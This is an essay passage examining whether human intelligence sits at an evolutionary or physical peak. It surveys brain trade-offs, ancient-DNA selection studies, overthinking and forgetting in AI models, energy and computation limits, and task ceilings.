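A larger brain would not necessarily be a much cleverer one. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the earlier chapter, gives the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability as about 0.4. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so brain size accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in ability.

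The demands on the brain have changed as well. Our ancestors needed to notice predators and enemies while doing something else, and it was rarely useful for them to concentrate on one thing for hours. Office workers often need to concentrate for hours and rarely need to watch for threats. Ritalin may improve concentration while reducing relaxed attention to one's surroundings, as Hills and Hertwig would predict, but someone who has to read a long contract might reasonably accept that trade-off.

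Cutting down on sleep is harder to justify. Modafinil lets people stay awake longer, and if sleep only saved energy, extra food could make up for the lost sleep. But sleep has other functions that nobody understands well, so Bostrom and Sandberg recommend caution. Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher, applied their challenge and Yudkowsky's law to drugs and supplements in an essay on what he calls the Algernon argument. He is sceptical of most of these substances, though less so of stimulants.

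#### Different values

People value many things besides leaving descendants, as their use of contraception shows. Many people want to choose when to have children, but a person who could switch off their fertility at will might well have left fewer descendants, which would explain why we did not evolve the ability.

Mathematical talent could be similar. It might bring someone a good career and a lot of pleasure but no additional children. Bostrom and Sandberg warn, however, that if an ability would have been easy to evolve but didn't, it probably reduced the number of descendants somehow, and that one should find out how before trying to increase it. The reason might be harmless, such as less interest in having a large family, or it might be a serious illness.

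#### What evolution could not do

Biological evolution cannot produce some improvements. Bostrom and Sandberg doubt that any animal could have evolved silicon chips in its head, however useful they might have been. Machines are made of different materials, so they may not share these limits, though they may have trade-offs of their own.

Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a large one would make them better. The appendix may be an example. It helps a little in fighting infection, but it easily becomes infected itself, and our ancestors might have been better off without it. Selection could not shrink it away gradually, because a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, although a surgeon can remove it in one step. The brain could similarly be stuck with an arrangement that no series of small improvements can escape,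 but this shows only that a better arrangement may exist.

Evolution is also slow. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation with an advantage of 0.1 per cent needs 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation, to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. A useful mutation that appeared 50,000 years ago might still be rare today. The fact that humans lack an improvement is therefore weaker evidence that it has a drawback, particularly if the improvement is small.

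Harmful mutations also limit human intelligence, because new ones keep appearing while selection removes the old ones. Suppose that a gene acquires a slightly harmful mutation in one of every 100,000 copies per generation, and that each mutated copy reduces its carrier's number of offspring by 0.1 per cent. The mutated version settles at a frequency of about 1 per cent, which is the mutation rate divided by the proportional reduction in offspring. People have two copies of each gene, so with a thousand such genes, the average person would carry about twenty of these mutations. Any that impair the brain reduce intelligence without a compensating benefit. A person with none of them would be more intelligent, but almost everyone carries some. It remains uncertain how much of the difference in intelligence between people is due to such mutations.

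### Evidence from DNA

If human intelligence is at a peak because of trade-offs, genetic variants that improve it should tend to do harm elsewhere. At least one variant, a mutation in the gene RIMS1, may do so. *Bibliography (347)*, a list of works that Branwen cites, includes a report on a family in which the mutation is associated with both better cognition and cone-rod dystrophy, an inherited disease that damages sight.

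Hills and Hertwig cite a much more contentious hypothesis almost as if it were an established fact. Cochran, Hardy and Harpending (2006) proposed that selection raised the average IQ of Ashkenazi Jews over roughly the past 2,000 years, and that several inherited diseases became more common as a side effect. Bostrom and Sandberg called the evidence indirect. Part of it was that people with one of these diseases were unusually likely to work in occupations that correlate with high IQ.

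The proposal resembles the well-established explanation of sickle-cell anaemia. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause the disease. If the hypothesis about IQ is right, healthy people with one copy of one of the disease variants should have higher IQs than comparable people with none. Bostrom and Sandberg treated this as an untested prediction. A disease variant can also become common by chance, without benefiting its carriers, in a population descended from a few people. When Bostrom and Sandberg revised their chapter with van der Merwe, their discussion of the sickle-cell variant no longer included the IQ example.

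Most genetic variants that affect intelligence have tiny effects, so geneticists add up those effects in a polygenic score. They count the variants a person carries, weight each by its estimated effect in living people, and use the total to predict a trait such as an intelligence-test result. They can also calculate the score from ancient DNA to find out whether the variants have become more or less common. If human intelligence had stayed at a fixed peak, we would expect little lasting change in the score.

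*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) searched the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years for changes beyond what migration and chance would produce. The genetic score that predicts intelligence-test results today rose by 0.74 standard deviations per ten thousand years, with a margin of error of 0.12. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ.) The score for years of schooling rose too.

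These are standard deviations of the score, not of intelligence. If the score explained 10 per cent of the differences in test results, a rise of 0.74 in the score would predict an increase of about 0.23 standard deviations in test results, or three and a half IQ points, under modern conditions. Nobody knows what effect the same rise would have had in a farming village 8,000 years ago. Akbari and colleagues stress that most of these people could not read and that nobody could have given them a modern intelligence test, so selection may have acted on another trait that the same variants affect.

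As the score for intelligence rose, the scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder fell by 0.74 and 0.63 standard deviations per ten thousand years. The score for body fat also fell, and the variants that reduced traits related to diabetes overlapped heavily with those that raised the scores for intelligence and schooling. At least among these common variants, higher predicted intelligence went with lower predicted risk of several diseases, contrary to what one would expect from a simple trade-off. But the overlap makes the result harder to interpret, since selection might have acted on metabolism and changed the score for intelligence as a by-product.

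Akbari and colleagues also did not find selection on variants associated with brain volume, although such variants tend to be associated with more schooling today. If intelligence did rise, it seems to have risen without any detectable genetic trend towards larger brains. The constraints of childbirth and the brain's energy needs may have limited its size without determining how well a brain of that size could work.

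Most of the rise happened before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trend was close to zero. These data are consistent with a peak that farming moved upwards, in which case the population may have slowly climbed to the new peak and then stopped. But if a change in how people lived could move the peak within a few thousand years, the peak is not a fixed limit on human intelligence.

*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports a similar rise in a smaller sample of 3,244 ancient people. But in regions of the genome that changed unusually fast in our ancestors, the part of the score related to language stayed level for about 20,000 years. A trade-off might have held it there, or raising it might have brought no advantage. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection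 for or against variants associated with dyslexia in the past 15,000 years. This is less surprising, because writing did not exist for most of that time.

Selection today may be going the other way. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) compared 33 polygenic scores with how many children people had, using data on 409,629 British people of European descent. People whose scores predicted more education, higher earnings and better health had fewer children. Variants associated with depression and heart disease were among those becoming more common. The effects were small, with several average scores changing by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation over 30 years of births.

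This is not evidence that the genes themselves lower fertility. *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept*, a critique of related research, points out that a polygenic score can reflect family background and culture as well as biology, and that tests of cognitive ability favour skills that schools teach. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, a review of the field, calls the data on selection for income and education conflicting.

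Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui offer an economic explanation. A higher wage makes children easier to afford, but it also means parents give up more income to look after them. The second effect seems to be stronger among poorer people and single parents, where the link between the scores and having fewer children was also strongest. Among people who became parents later, selection ran in the opposite direction. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* likewise found that selection on when people have children was generally strongest among the least educated.

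In modern Britain, then, the main evolutionary disadvantage of these variants appears to be that carriers have fewer children, not that they have worse health. Selection acts against the variants even when carriers are content with the number of children they have.

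## Which of these drawbacks a machine would share

Many of the trade-offs that limit human intelligence come from having a body. In its press release about Hills and Hertwig's paper, the University of Warwick placed human intelligence in a "sweet spot" but exempted computers. Other drawbacks might come from the problems that any intelligent system has to solve, and a machine would not avoid those just by being made of silicon.

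### The human constraints

A machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull or through a birth canal, so engineers can spread it over a whole building.

The brain's 400 kilocalories a day amount to about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. Our ancestors had to find that energy as food to survive, whereas a machine can use thousands of watts as long as somebody pays for the electricity.

Signals travel at about 100 metres per second in the fastest nerve fibres and about 200 million metres per second in a cable. In the time a nerve signal takes to cross 15 centimetres of brain, a signal in a cable could travel 300 kilometres. A machine can therefore be far larger than a brain before delays between its parts become equally long, though faster signals don't make it two million times more intelligent.

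Two other constraints are a short life and the inability to copy what one has learned. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) attributes much that is distinctive about human thought to these and to the fixed capacity of a single brain. People have less than a million hours in which to learn, so they have to learn from little data. Their brains have limited computing capacity, so they break problems into smaller ones. They cannot transfer the contents of one brain to another, so they rely on language, teaching and writing.

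None of these limits has to apply to machines. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best human Go players, trained on several human lifetimes of simulated play. The language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculates that a person would have to talk non-stop for more than 5,000 years to say that much. Engineers can also add computing power and copy what one machine has learned directly to another.

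Griffiths concludes only that machines may have a different kind of intelligence, and his examples suggest that human limits also have advantages. A computer can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by using an enormous table of solutions. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, so by his definition removing a limit might make a machine more skilful without making it more intelligent. In some kinds of work, machines also face the same limits as humans. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, and a program that adapts to a new user has to learn from a few examples before the user gives up on it.

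Machines have equivalents of disease, such as worn-out parts, programming errors and computer viruses. But engineers can replace a broken chip and restore a program from a backup. Copies of a program are normally exact, so they don't accumulate harmful mutations as families of animals do. However, identical copies also share the same weaknesses, so an attack that disables one could disable them all.

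### Thinking too long

Hills and Hertwig's problem of when to stop does not depend on biology. It also arises for reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Longer reasoning generally makes these models more accurate, but there are exceptions.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning would make models less accurate. In one set-up, they asked a model for a particular amount of reasoning. In the other, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

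The simplest task begins with something like "You have an apple and an orange", continues with irrelevant statistics or computer code, and ends with the question of how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. With irrelevant statistics, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time when it reasoned little or not at all, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length. With five distractions and the length of reasoning left to the model, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

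Long reasoning may be a symptom of confusion instead of a cause of mistakes, since a confused model may both write more and answer wrongly. This could explain the result for DeepSeek R1, whose accuracy did not collapse when the experimenters requested a particular amount of reasoning. It explains Claude Opus 4's result less well, because that model got worse in both set-ups.

The models also mistook easy questions for famous hard ones. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Some models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its solution, although the answer was 1. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely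 corrected this.

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks that would produce the effect, so their results don't show how common it is. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also reports mixed results. Without distractions, longer reasoning was associated with better results on two of four tests and worse results on the other two. When distractions were added, it was associated with worse results on all four.

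A more direct method is to cut off a chain of reasoning at different points and make the model answer from what it has written so far. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, using six fairly small models on mathematics, science and programming questions. They collected 16 chains of reasoning for each question and 16 answers at each cut. On average, 64.3 per cent of the reasoning came after accuracy had first reached its peak, and final accuracy was 9 percentage points below that peak.

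Most of this extra reasoning was useless rather than harmful. On one set of mathematics problems, 79 per cent of the reasoning came after the best stopping point, but accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On difficult science questions, 61 per cent came after that point, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. Guan and colleagues found that the best stopping point varied considerably between attempts at the same question, so a fixed time limit would not solve the problem.

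These losses partly reflect hindsight, because nobody can identify the best stopping point without knowing the right answer. Suppose a student makes five independent random guesses at a question with four options. The last guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right, but there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one of the five is. If an examiner stopped the student at the first right answer, the improvement would look like evidence of severe overthinking, even though the student was only guessing.

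*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that guessing is not the whole explanation. For the five models it studied, all of which reason about images, stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 per cent on average. The models reached a right answer and then abandoned it 24 per cent of the time on questions without options, but only 11 per cent of the time on multiple-choice questions, where the effect should have been stronger if lucky guesses were responsible. Existing methods of stopping early cut out much of the useless reasoning but did not prevent models from abandoning right answers.

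### Whether better models still overthink

Longer reasoning can make the answer a model gives most often more reliable, even when it makes a single answer less reliable. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained versions of the same models to reason at different lengths. On a mathematics competition, one model got 24.7 per cent right when it used about 6,600 tokens and 19.5 per cent when it used over 12,000. But across their tests, the answer a model gave most often over repeated attempts kept getting more accurate with length, even where average accuracy did not improve.

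A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that with short reasoning a model answers five problems out of ten correctly 90 per cent of the time and always fails on the other five. Its average accuracy is 45 per cent. With long reasoning it answers seven problems correctly 60 per cent of the time and always fails on the other three, so its average accuracy falls to 42 per cent. But if it answers each problem many times and takes the most frequent answer, it solves seven problems with long reasoning and only five with short. The peak that Nohara and colleagues found therefore applies to a machine that answers once. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes more generally that extra computation works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to evaluate or combine them.

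Training also helps. *SmartThinker* (2026) describes a method that shortened a small model's reasoning by 36 per cent on average while raising its accuracy from 55.8 to 56.5 per cent. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained model that answered questions about sound did far worse when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning, its accuracy instead rose with length, to 76.5 per cent. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised it to 77.1 per cent with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The model still had a best length, but its accuracy at that length was much higher than before.

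The best length of reasoning depends on the task and the model. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that the best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for larger, more capable models of the same family. Its explanation is that larger models are more prone to overfitting, or learning accidental features of their training examples, and that longer reasoning increases this risk. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which a flaw left by training grows with each step of reasoning. In this model, the best number of steps increases without limit as training improves towards a critical level.

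Suppose that each step of reasoning halves the original error but adds a new error of 0.01. After *t* steps the total error is 2^(−*t*) + 0.01*t*, which is smallest at six steps. If better training reduces the new error to 0.001 per step, the best number of steps is nine. If there is no new error, further reasoning always helps.

Developers have given users ways to control overthinking but have not eliminated it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it warned that the model's more careful reasoning could add cost and delay on simple tasks, and advised users who noticed overthinking to lower the model's "effort" setting. The model can also decide when deeper reasoning would help. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, describes effort settings for later models too, including Claude Opus 5.5.

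### Forgetting old skills

People who learn Spanish don't usually forget how to do algebra, but a neural network can lose an old skill when it learns a new one. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, occurs because both skills depend on the same adjustable numbers, and training for the new skill may overwrite the values that the old one needs. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) explains that further training a language model on a narrow subject can damage its general knowledge and reasoning.

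*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier results, including drops of about 2 and 10 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. One listed study, by Luo and colleagues, found that forgetting got worse as models got larger. If this were generally true, it would matter a great deal, because a peak requires a drawback that grows with ability. But another study found that some models barely forgot anything, and a third suggested that training had made the model misidentify the task rather than erasing its old abilities.

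How much a model forgets when it learns a new task depends heavily on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training reinforces the good ones. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared the two by training dozens of models on the same prompts and then testing their earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for a given improvement on the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning in two families of models, with equal or better results on the new task. They attribute the advantage to the model learning from its own answers.

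There may be a trade-off between remembering and learning quickly. In a small model learning to answer science questions, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the earlier abilities but took longer to teach the new one. More encouragingly, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that penalising a model for departing too far from its original behaviour greatly reduced forgetting, and the model still learned the new task. Without the penalty, forgetting was substantial even when training adjusted fewer than 1 per cent as many numbers as the model contained.

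A machine's owner can also use a simpler remedy and keep a copy of the old version. If a model gets better at chemistry but worse at law, the owner can use the new version for chemistry and the old one for law. This costs more and doesn't help with a problem that needs both skills at once, but the owner need not lose any abilities when the model learns something new.

### Generality and coordination

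Kelly compares a general intelligence to a Swiss army knife, which does many things but none of them very well. Research on forgetting shows that narrow training can damage other abilities. But when engineers add resources to a machine, several of its abilities can improve together.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor at programming, finding information in long documents, and professional tasks in fields such as finance and law. It led by 190 Elo points on the professional tasks, an expected score of about 0.75 against the earlier model. These are a company's claims about its own product, and a specialist program might still do better in any one field. But they suggest that current models can still improve at some kinds of work without getting worse at others.

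A general machine can also use specialist programs, much as a person uses a calculator. The difficulty is then coordinating them, which is the same worry Good had about very large brains.

Suppose each program in a team can do one unit of work an hour but spends 1 per cent of its time keeping each colleague informed. Ten programs produce 9.1 units an hour, fifty produce 25.5 and ninety produce only 9.9. The best size is about fifty. If keeping a colleague informed takes half as long, ninety programs produce about 50 units an hour, and the best size is about a hundred.

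Real teams of AI programs seem to face some version of this problem. Anthropic introduced teams of programs that work in parallel, but recommended them mainly for tasks that divide into independent parts, such as reviewing a large collection of code. The *Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* lists as a known limitation that extra computation may add little or even reduce accuracy, and its examples include research on groups of agents.

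Machines might still coordinate more easily than people do. As Griffiths points out, they can transfer data or the state of a computation directly, without putting it into words. One system could even control several bodies, with no separate minds to keep informed.

### Electricity, chips and money

Machines have expenses that brains do not, and the hardware often costs more than the electricity. A machine that draws 10 kilowatts uses as much power as 500 brains, but at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs only $1.50 an hour. If its chips and other equipment cost $300,000 and last four years, they add about $8.60 an hour. These figures are illustrative and exclude the cost of developing the model.

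Longer reasoning costs more. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens that Claude Opus 4.6 produced. The models that Guan and colleagues tested used an average of 8,281 tokens of reasoning per question, which would cost about 21 cents at that price. About 13 cents of this would pay for reasoning after accuracy had peaked, which would come to $130,000 for a million questions.

Kelly argues that cost will prevent machines from reproducing human thought. He says that the principle often cited in support of brains in silicon, that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, assumes unlimited time and memory. In practice, he argues, two very different machines won't run the same process at the same speed, so only something like brain tissue could think in a very human way. Such tissue would be extremely expensive, and the more closely it resembled a brain, the more sense it would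 make to spend nine months producing a human being instead.

Kelly's premise about time is right, but his inference is too strong. An ordinary laptop can run games written for an old console with entirely different chips. It runs them at full speed, even though most of its computation goes into imitating the console, because it is so much faster than the console was. Whether a computer could imitate a brain this way depends on how much computation that would take. It might take far too much, in which case Kelly would be right about emulation.

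That would not make Kelly right about intelligence. A machine can do a person's intellectual work without reproducing the person's thoughts, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Kelly accepts this and even considers it AI's chief advantage that it can think differently from people. His comparison with childbirth also leaves out education. Producing a physicist takes about 25 years rather than nine months, and no one can copy the physicist afterwards.

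### Which drawbacks could produce a peak

Overthinking and poor coordination arise only when a machine's extra capacity is used. A machine that can reason for an hour can also stop after a minute, and someone with ninety programs can leave forty switched off. So the extra capacity does no harm as long as the machine or its owner knows roughly when to stop using it. Forgetting does no lasting harm if the owner keeps the old version of the machine. These drawbacks can make extra capacity useless, or harmful if used badly, but a sensible owner need not end up worse off than with a less capable machine.

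Money is different because an owner has to pay for the capacity whether or not it is useful. Suppose each new level of intelligence adds $100 to the value of an hour's work but makes the machine ten times as expensive to run.

| Level of intelligence | Value of an hour's work | Cost of an hour | Net benefit | Net benefit if costs fall by 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $1 | $99 | $99.90 |
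| 2 | $200 | $10 | $190 | $199 |
| 3 | $300 | $100 | $200 | $290 |
| 4 | $400 | $1,000 | −$600 | $300 |
| 5 | $500 | $10,000 | −$9,500 | −$500 |

At the original costs, the peak is at level 3, and a more intelligent machine would lose money. After costs fall by 90 per cent, the peak is at level 4. Running costs can therefore produce a peak, but it moves whenever chips or programs become cheaper. The human level could be on any row of the table, because the price of chips is unrelated to how much food our ancestors could find.

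A better reason to expect a peak near the human level, at least in some jobs, is that more intelligence would add little to the value of the work. People designed most jobs for people. A shop needs accurate accounts, and a genius's accounts are worth little more than a competent bookkeeper's, so a shopkeeper would have no reason to pay for a machine much more intelligent than the bookkeeper. But in medical research, investment or war, a slightly better result than anyone else's can be worth a fortune, so buyers would have good reason to pay for a machine more intelligent than people.

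## Limits set by physics, computation and the task

Cheaper chips can move a peak that comes from running costs, but some limits apply to any mind, whatever its material or budget. Fox (2024) states in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no machine will ever break the laws of physics or compute anything that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, cannot. These limits would keep machines from surpassing us only if they lay near the human level.

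### Signals, energy and heat

Nothing travels faster than light, so the parts of a large machine have to wait for one another's signals. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, point out that light covers 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of the H100, an NVIDIA chip for AI. Similarly, the brain's fastest signals take about as long to cross it as a single nerve impulse lasts. But even a machine the size of the Earth could react faster than a person, because light could cross that distance in about 43 milliseconds, while a person needs around a quarter of a second to press a button after seeing a flash. Most of such a machine's work would still have to involve only nearby parts.

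Computation also requires a minimum amount of energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules. Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, and the gate keeps no record of which.

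Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, assumes that one simple arithmetic operation erases about ten bits. At Landauer's limit, a joule would then be enough for about 30 million trillion operations. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the present kind of chip could reach 4,700 trillion operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency, though the true figure could easily be five times higher or lower. Their estimate is below Landauer's limit because a chip needs ten to a hundred times the minimum energy to store a bit reliably, and each operation has to switch at least 30 transistors and charge the wires between them.

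NVIDIA's figures for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its newer Rubin chips work out to about 20 trillion operations per joule. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations. For a brain running at 20 watts for 30 years, that is about 50 trillion operations per joule.

| | Trillions of operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Site with Rubin chips | 20 |
| Human brain | 50 |
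| Estimated ceiling for the present kind of chip | 4,700 |
| Landauer's limit | 30,000,000 |

The operations differ in precision, and the brain's figure is little more than a guess, so only large differences are meaningful. By these figures, the brain is about as efficient as current chips and far less efficient than either limit allows.

Other estimates of the brain's efficiency conflict. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements showing that the blowfly's visual system uses about 5 × 10^(−14) joules per bit, some 17 million times Landauer's minimum. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* concludes that the human brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum. But this calculation treats each new stretch of a neuron's changing voltage as erasing the previous one. It implies that the brain erases about 8 × 10^20 bits per second, or nine billion for each of its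 86 billion neurons. A neuron can fire at most about a thousand times a second, so most of those bits can hardly contribute to thought.

Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, it would only show what is possible with 20 watts, and the site with Rubin chips uses as much power as five million brains.

Moving information can take more energy than processing it. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a chip may need about 64,000 times as much energy to fetch two numbers from memory as to add them. The gap is smaller in the brain. *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence* cites an estimate that the brain uses 0.1 watts for computing in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication.

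Nearly all of this energy ends up as heat, which has to leave through the machine's surface. A cube twice as wide has eight times the volume but only four times the surface. Engineers who enlarge a machine therefore have to cool it harder or spread it out, and spreading it out lengthens the delays.

These limits could start to slow progress within decades. Ho and colleagues report that the efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years. Going beyond Landauer's limit would require reversible computing, which avoids erasing information by keeping enough to reconstruct the inputs of every step. Ho and colleagues consider such designs very hard to build with present technology.

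People can get more computation by building more chips as well as by making chips more efficient. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. It thinks their energy supply could grow about 300,000-fold using sunlight that reaches the Earth, and another billionfold using everything the Sun emits.

Physics leaves a lot of room for machines to do more computation than the brain, but more computation may not bring more intelligence. Walsh, adapting an idea of Vinge's, remarks that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Extra power can also go into work that a brain does with little energy. The supercomputer in the Blue Brain Project, which simulates neural tissue, uses about 400,000 watts according to *Information Thermodynamics*, at least 20,000 times as much as a human brain.

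### Problems that grow faster than computers

Suppose a removal firm wants to find the combination of boxes that best fills a van. Each box is either in or out, so every extra box doubles the number of combinations. A computer that checks a billion combinations per second can check every combination of 30 boxes in about a second. One a thousand times faster can handle only 40 boxes in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. If chips reached Landauer's limit and used all the Sun's energy, computing power would grow by a factor of about 10^20 on Forethought's figures, which would be enough for 66 more boxes.

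People face the same doubling and are much slower. Someone who checks one combination per second can handle 11 boxes in an hour, while the first computer can handle 41. The difficulty of the problem limits machines too, but at a level well above ours.

The firm doesn't need the perfect answer either. Walsh acknowledges that results about computational complexity are mostly about the worst case, while AI relies heavily on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually find a good answer quickly. For example, loading the largest boxes first might fill 95 per cent of the space that the best combination would, so a more intelligent planner could improve on it by only about 5 per cent. Walsh adds that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman machine could not solve some classes of problem well.

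Some problems have no general solution, however fast the computer. For example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Fox believes that no physical device can do this either, based on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical process can. This includes quantum computers. They could factor large numbers much faster than ordinary computers, but a Turing machine could eventually factor the same numbers. The thesis is not a theorem, so a discovery in physics could overturn it.

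The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue against Chalmers. He puts ordinary computers in one class and hypothetical machines that can compute more than any Turing machine in a higher one. He argues that a machine in the lower class can never create one in the higher class, so a sequence of machines that starts with ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. He also argues that people belong to the higher class, which would mean that ordinary AI could not even reach the human level.

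Chalmers answers that a system's class does not determine how intelligent it is. If people are in the lower class, then so are mice and apes, and intelligence varies enormously within that class, from mice to Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of it. Chalmers's reply seems decisive against Bringsjord's main argument.

Chalmers also sees little reason to think that people belong to the higher class. If they did, their brains would presumably rely on some natural process that goes beyond computation, and engineers might build a machine that uses it. An ordinary AI could even direct the work, since the theory limits only what it can calculate, not what it can build. If the physical Church-Turing thesis is right, no such process exists and nothing belongs to the higher class.

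### Limits of the task

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives noughts and crosses as an example of a task with a best possible performance. Many adults already play it perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw with them. The human level is a ceiling for this game, and also for telling the time from a clock.

Chess also has a perfect strategy, but nobody can find it by following every possible game to the end. Hutter suggests that the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Chess programs already play far better than any person, so the limit in chess is above the human level.

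Hutter also asks whether people might be close to the highest possible intelligence across all tasks. Behaviour that looks irrational sometimes makes sense once we know what the person wanted, so people may be better at achieving their goals than they appear. He doubts we are near the limit but says he cannot rule it out.

A lack of information also limits performance. If a machine thinks faster while the world around it keeps the same pace, it has more time to consider each observation but gets no more observations. Hutter thinks there may be a limit to how much the extra time helps. A doctor who knows only a patient's temperature can't make a reliable diagnosis, however long she thinks.

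In chaotic systems, even plentiful information soon loses its value because small errors grow quickly. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once it is wrong by 1 degree. If the initial measurements are accurate to 1/32 of a degree, the error can double five times, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate allow about ten more doublings, or 20 more days. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones.

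These gains come from better instruments. Once a forecaster is making the best possible use of the measurements, more intelligence won't improve the forecast, although it might help someone design a better thermometer.

### Where the limits lie

Walsh's "limits of intelligence" argument begins with physical limits, such as the speed of light and the impossibility of knowing when a radioactive atom will decay. He suggests that intelligence may also have limits that emerge from its complexity. His example is Dunbar's number, which comes from a correlation between primates' brain size and social group size and suggests that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships.

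Walsh declines to place the limit either near the human level or far above it. This is reasonable for limits nobody has identified, but we know more about some of the others. Walsh himself expects the physical limits on electronic machines to be much higher than the biological limits on brains, and the energy figures support this. Dunbar's number is also an awkward example for his purpose, because if the limit on relationships rises with brain size, a machine larger than a brain should be able to exceed it.

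Ord lists several ceilings at which AI might stop improving. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. It might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents, and it could lose a game that was stacked against it.

Resources set another limit. Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and reaching many of the others would take a very long time, so a mind that needed a galaxy's resources would have to wait. But this limit is far above the level of a human brain, which runs on 20 watts.

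The other limits on Ord's list are plateaus, since a different method might go further. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Ho and colleagues' estimate of such a chip's energy efficiency is about 6,000 times below Forethought's figure for Landauer's limit. The best possible neural network may use computation much less efficiently than an undiscovered method would. Training data may lack information about many subjects, especially those where people's knowledge is hard to put into words. Progress could also stop earlier because of a weakness in the AI that begins the process, or because the system becomes too large and complex to improve.

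Of these, training data is the most likely to cause a plateau near the human level, because people produced so much of it. A chess program that only imitates masters' games has no obvious way to become much better than the masters. A program that plays against itself can go further, because the rules determine which side won. Ord suspects that AI may stop improving in subjects where there is no such clear way to judge its answers, and he is not sure that even unlimited computing power would help.

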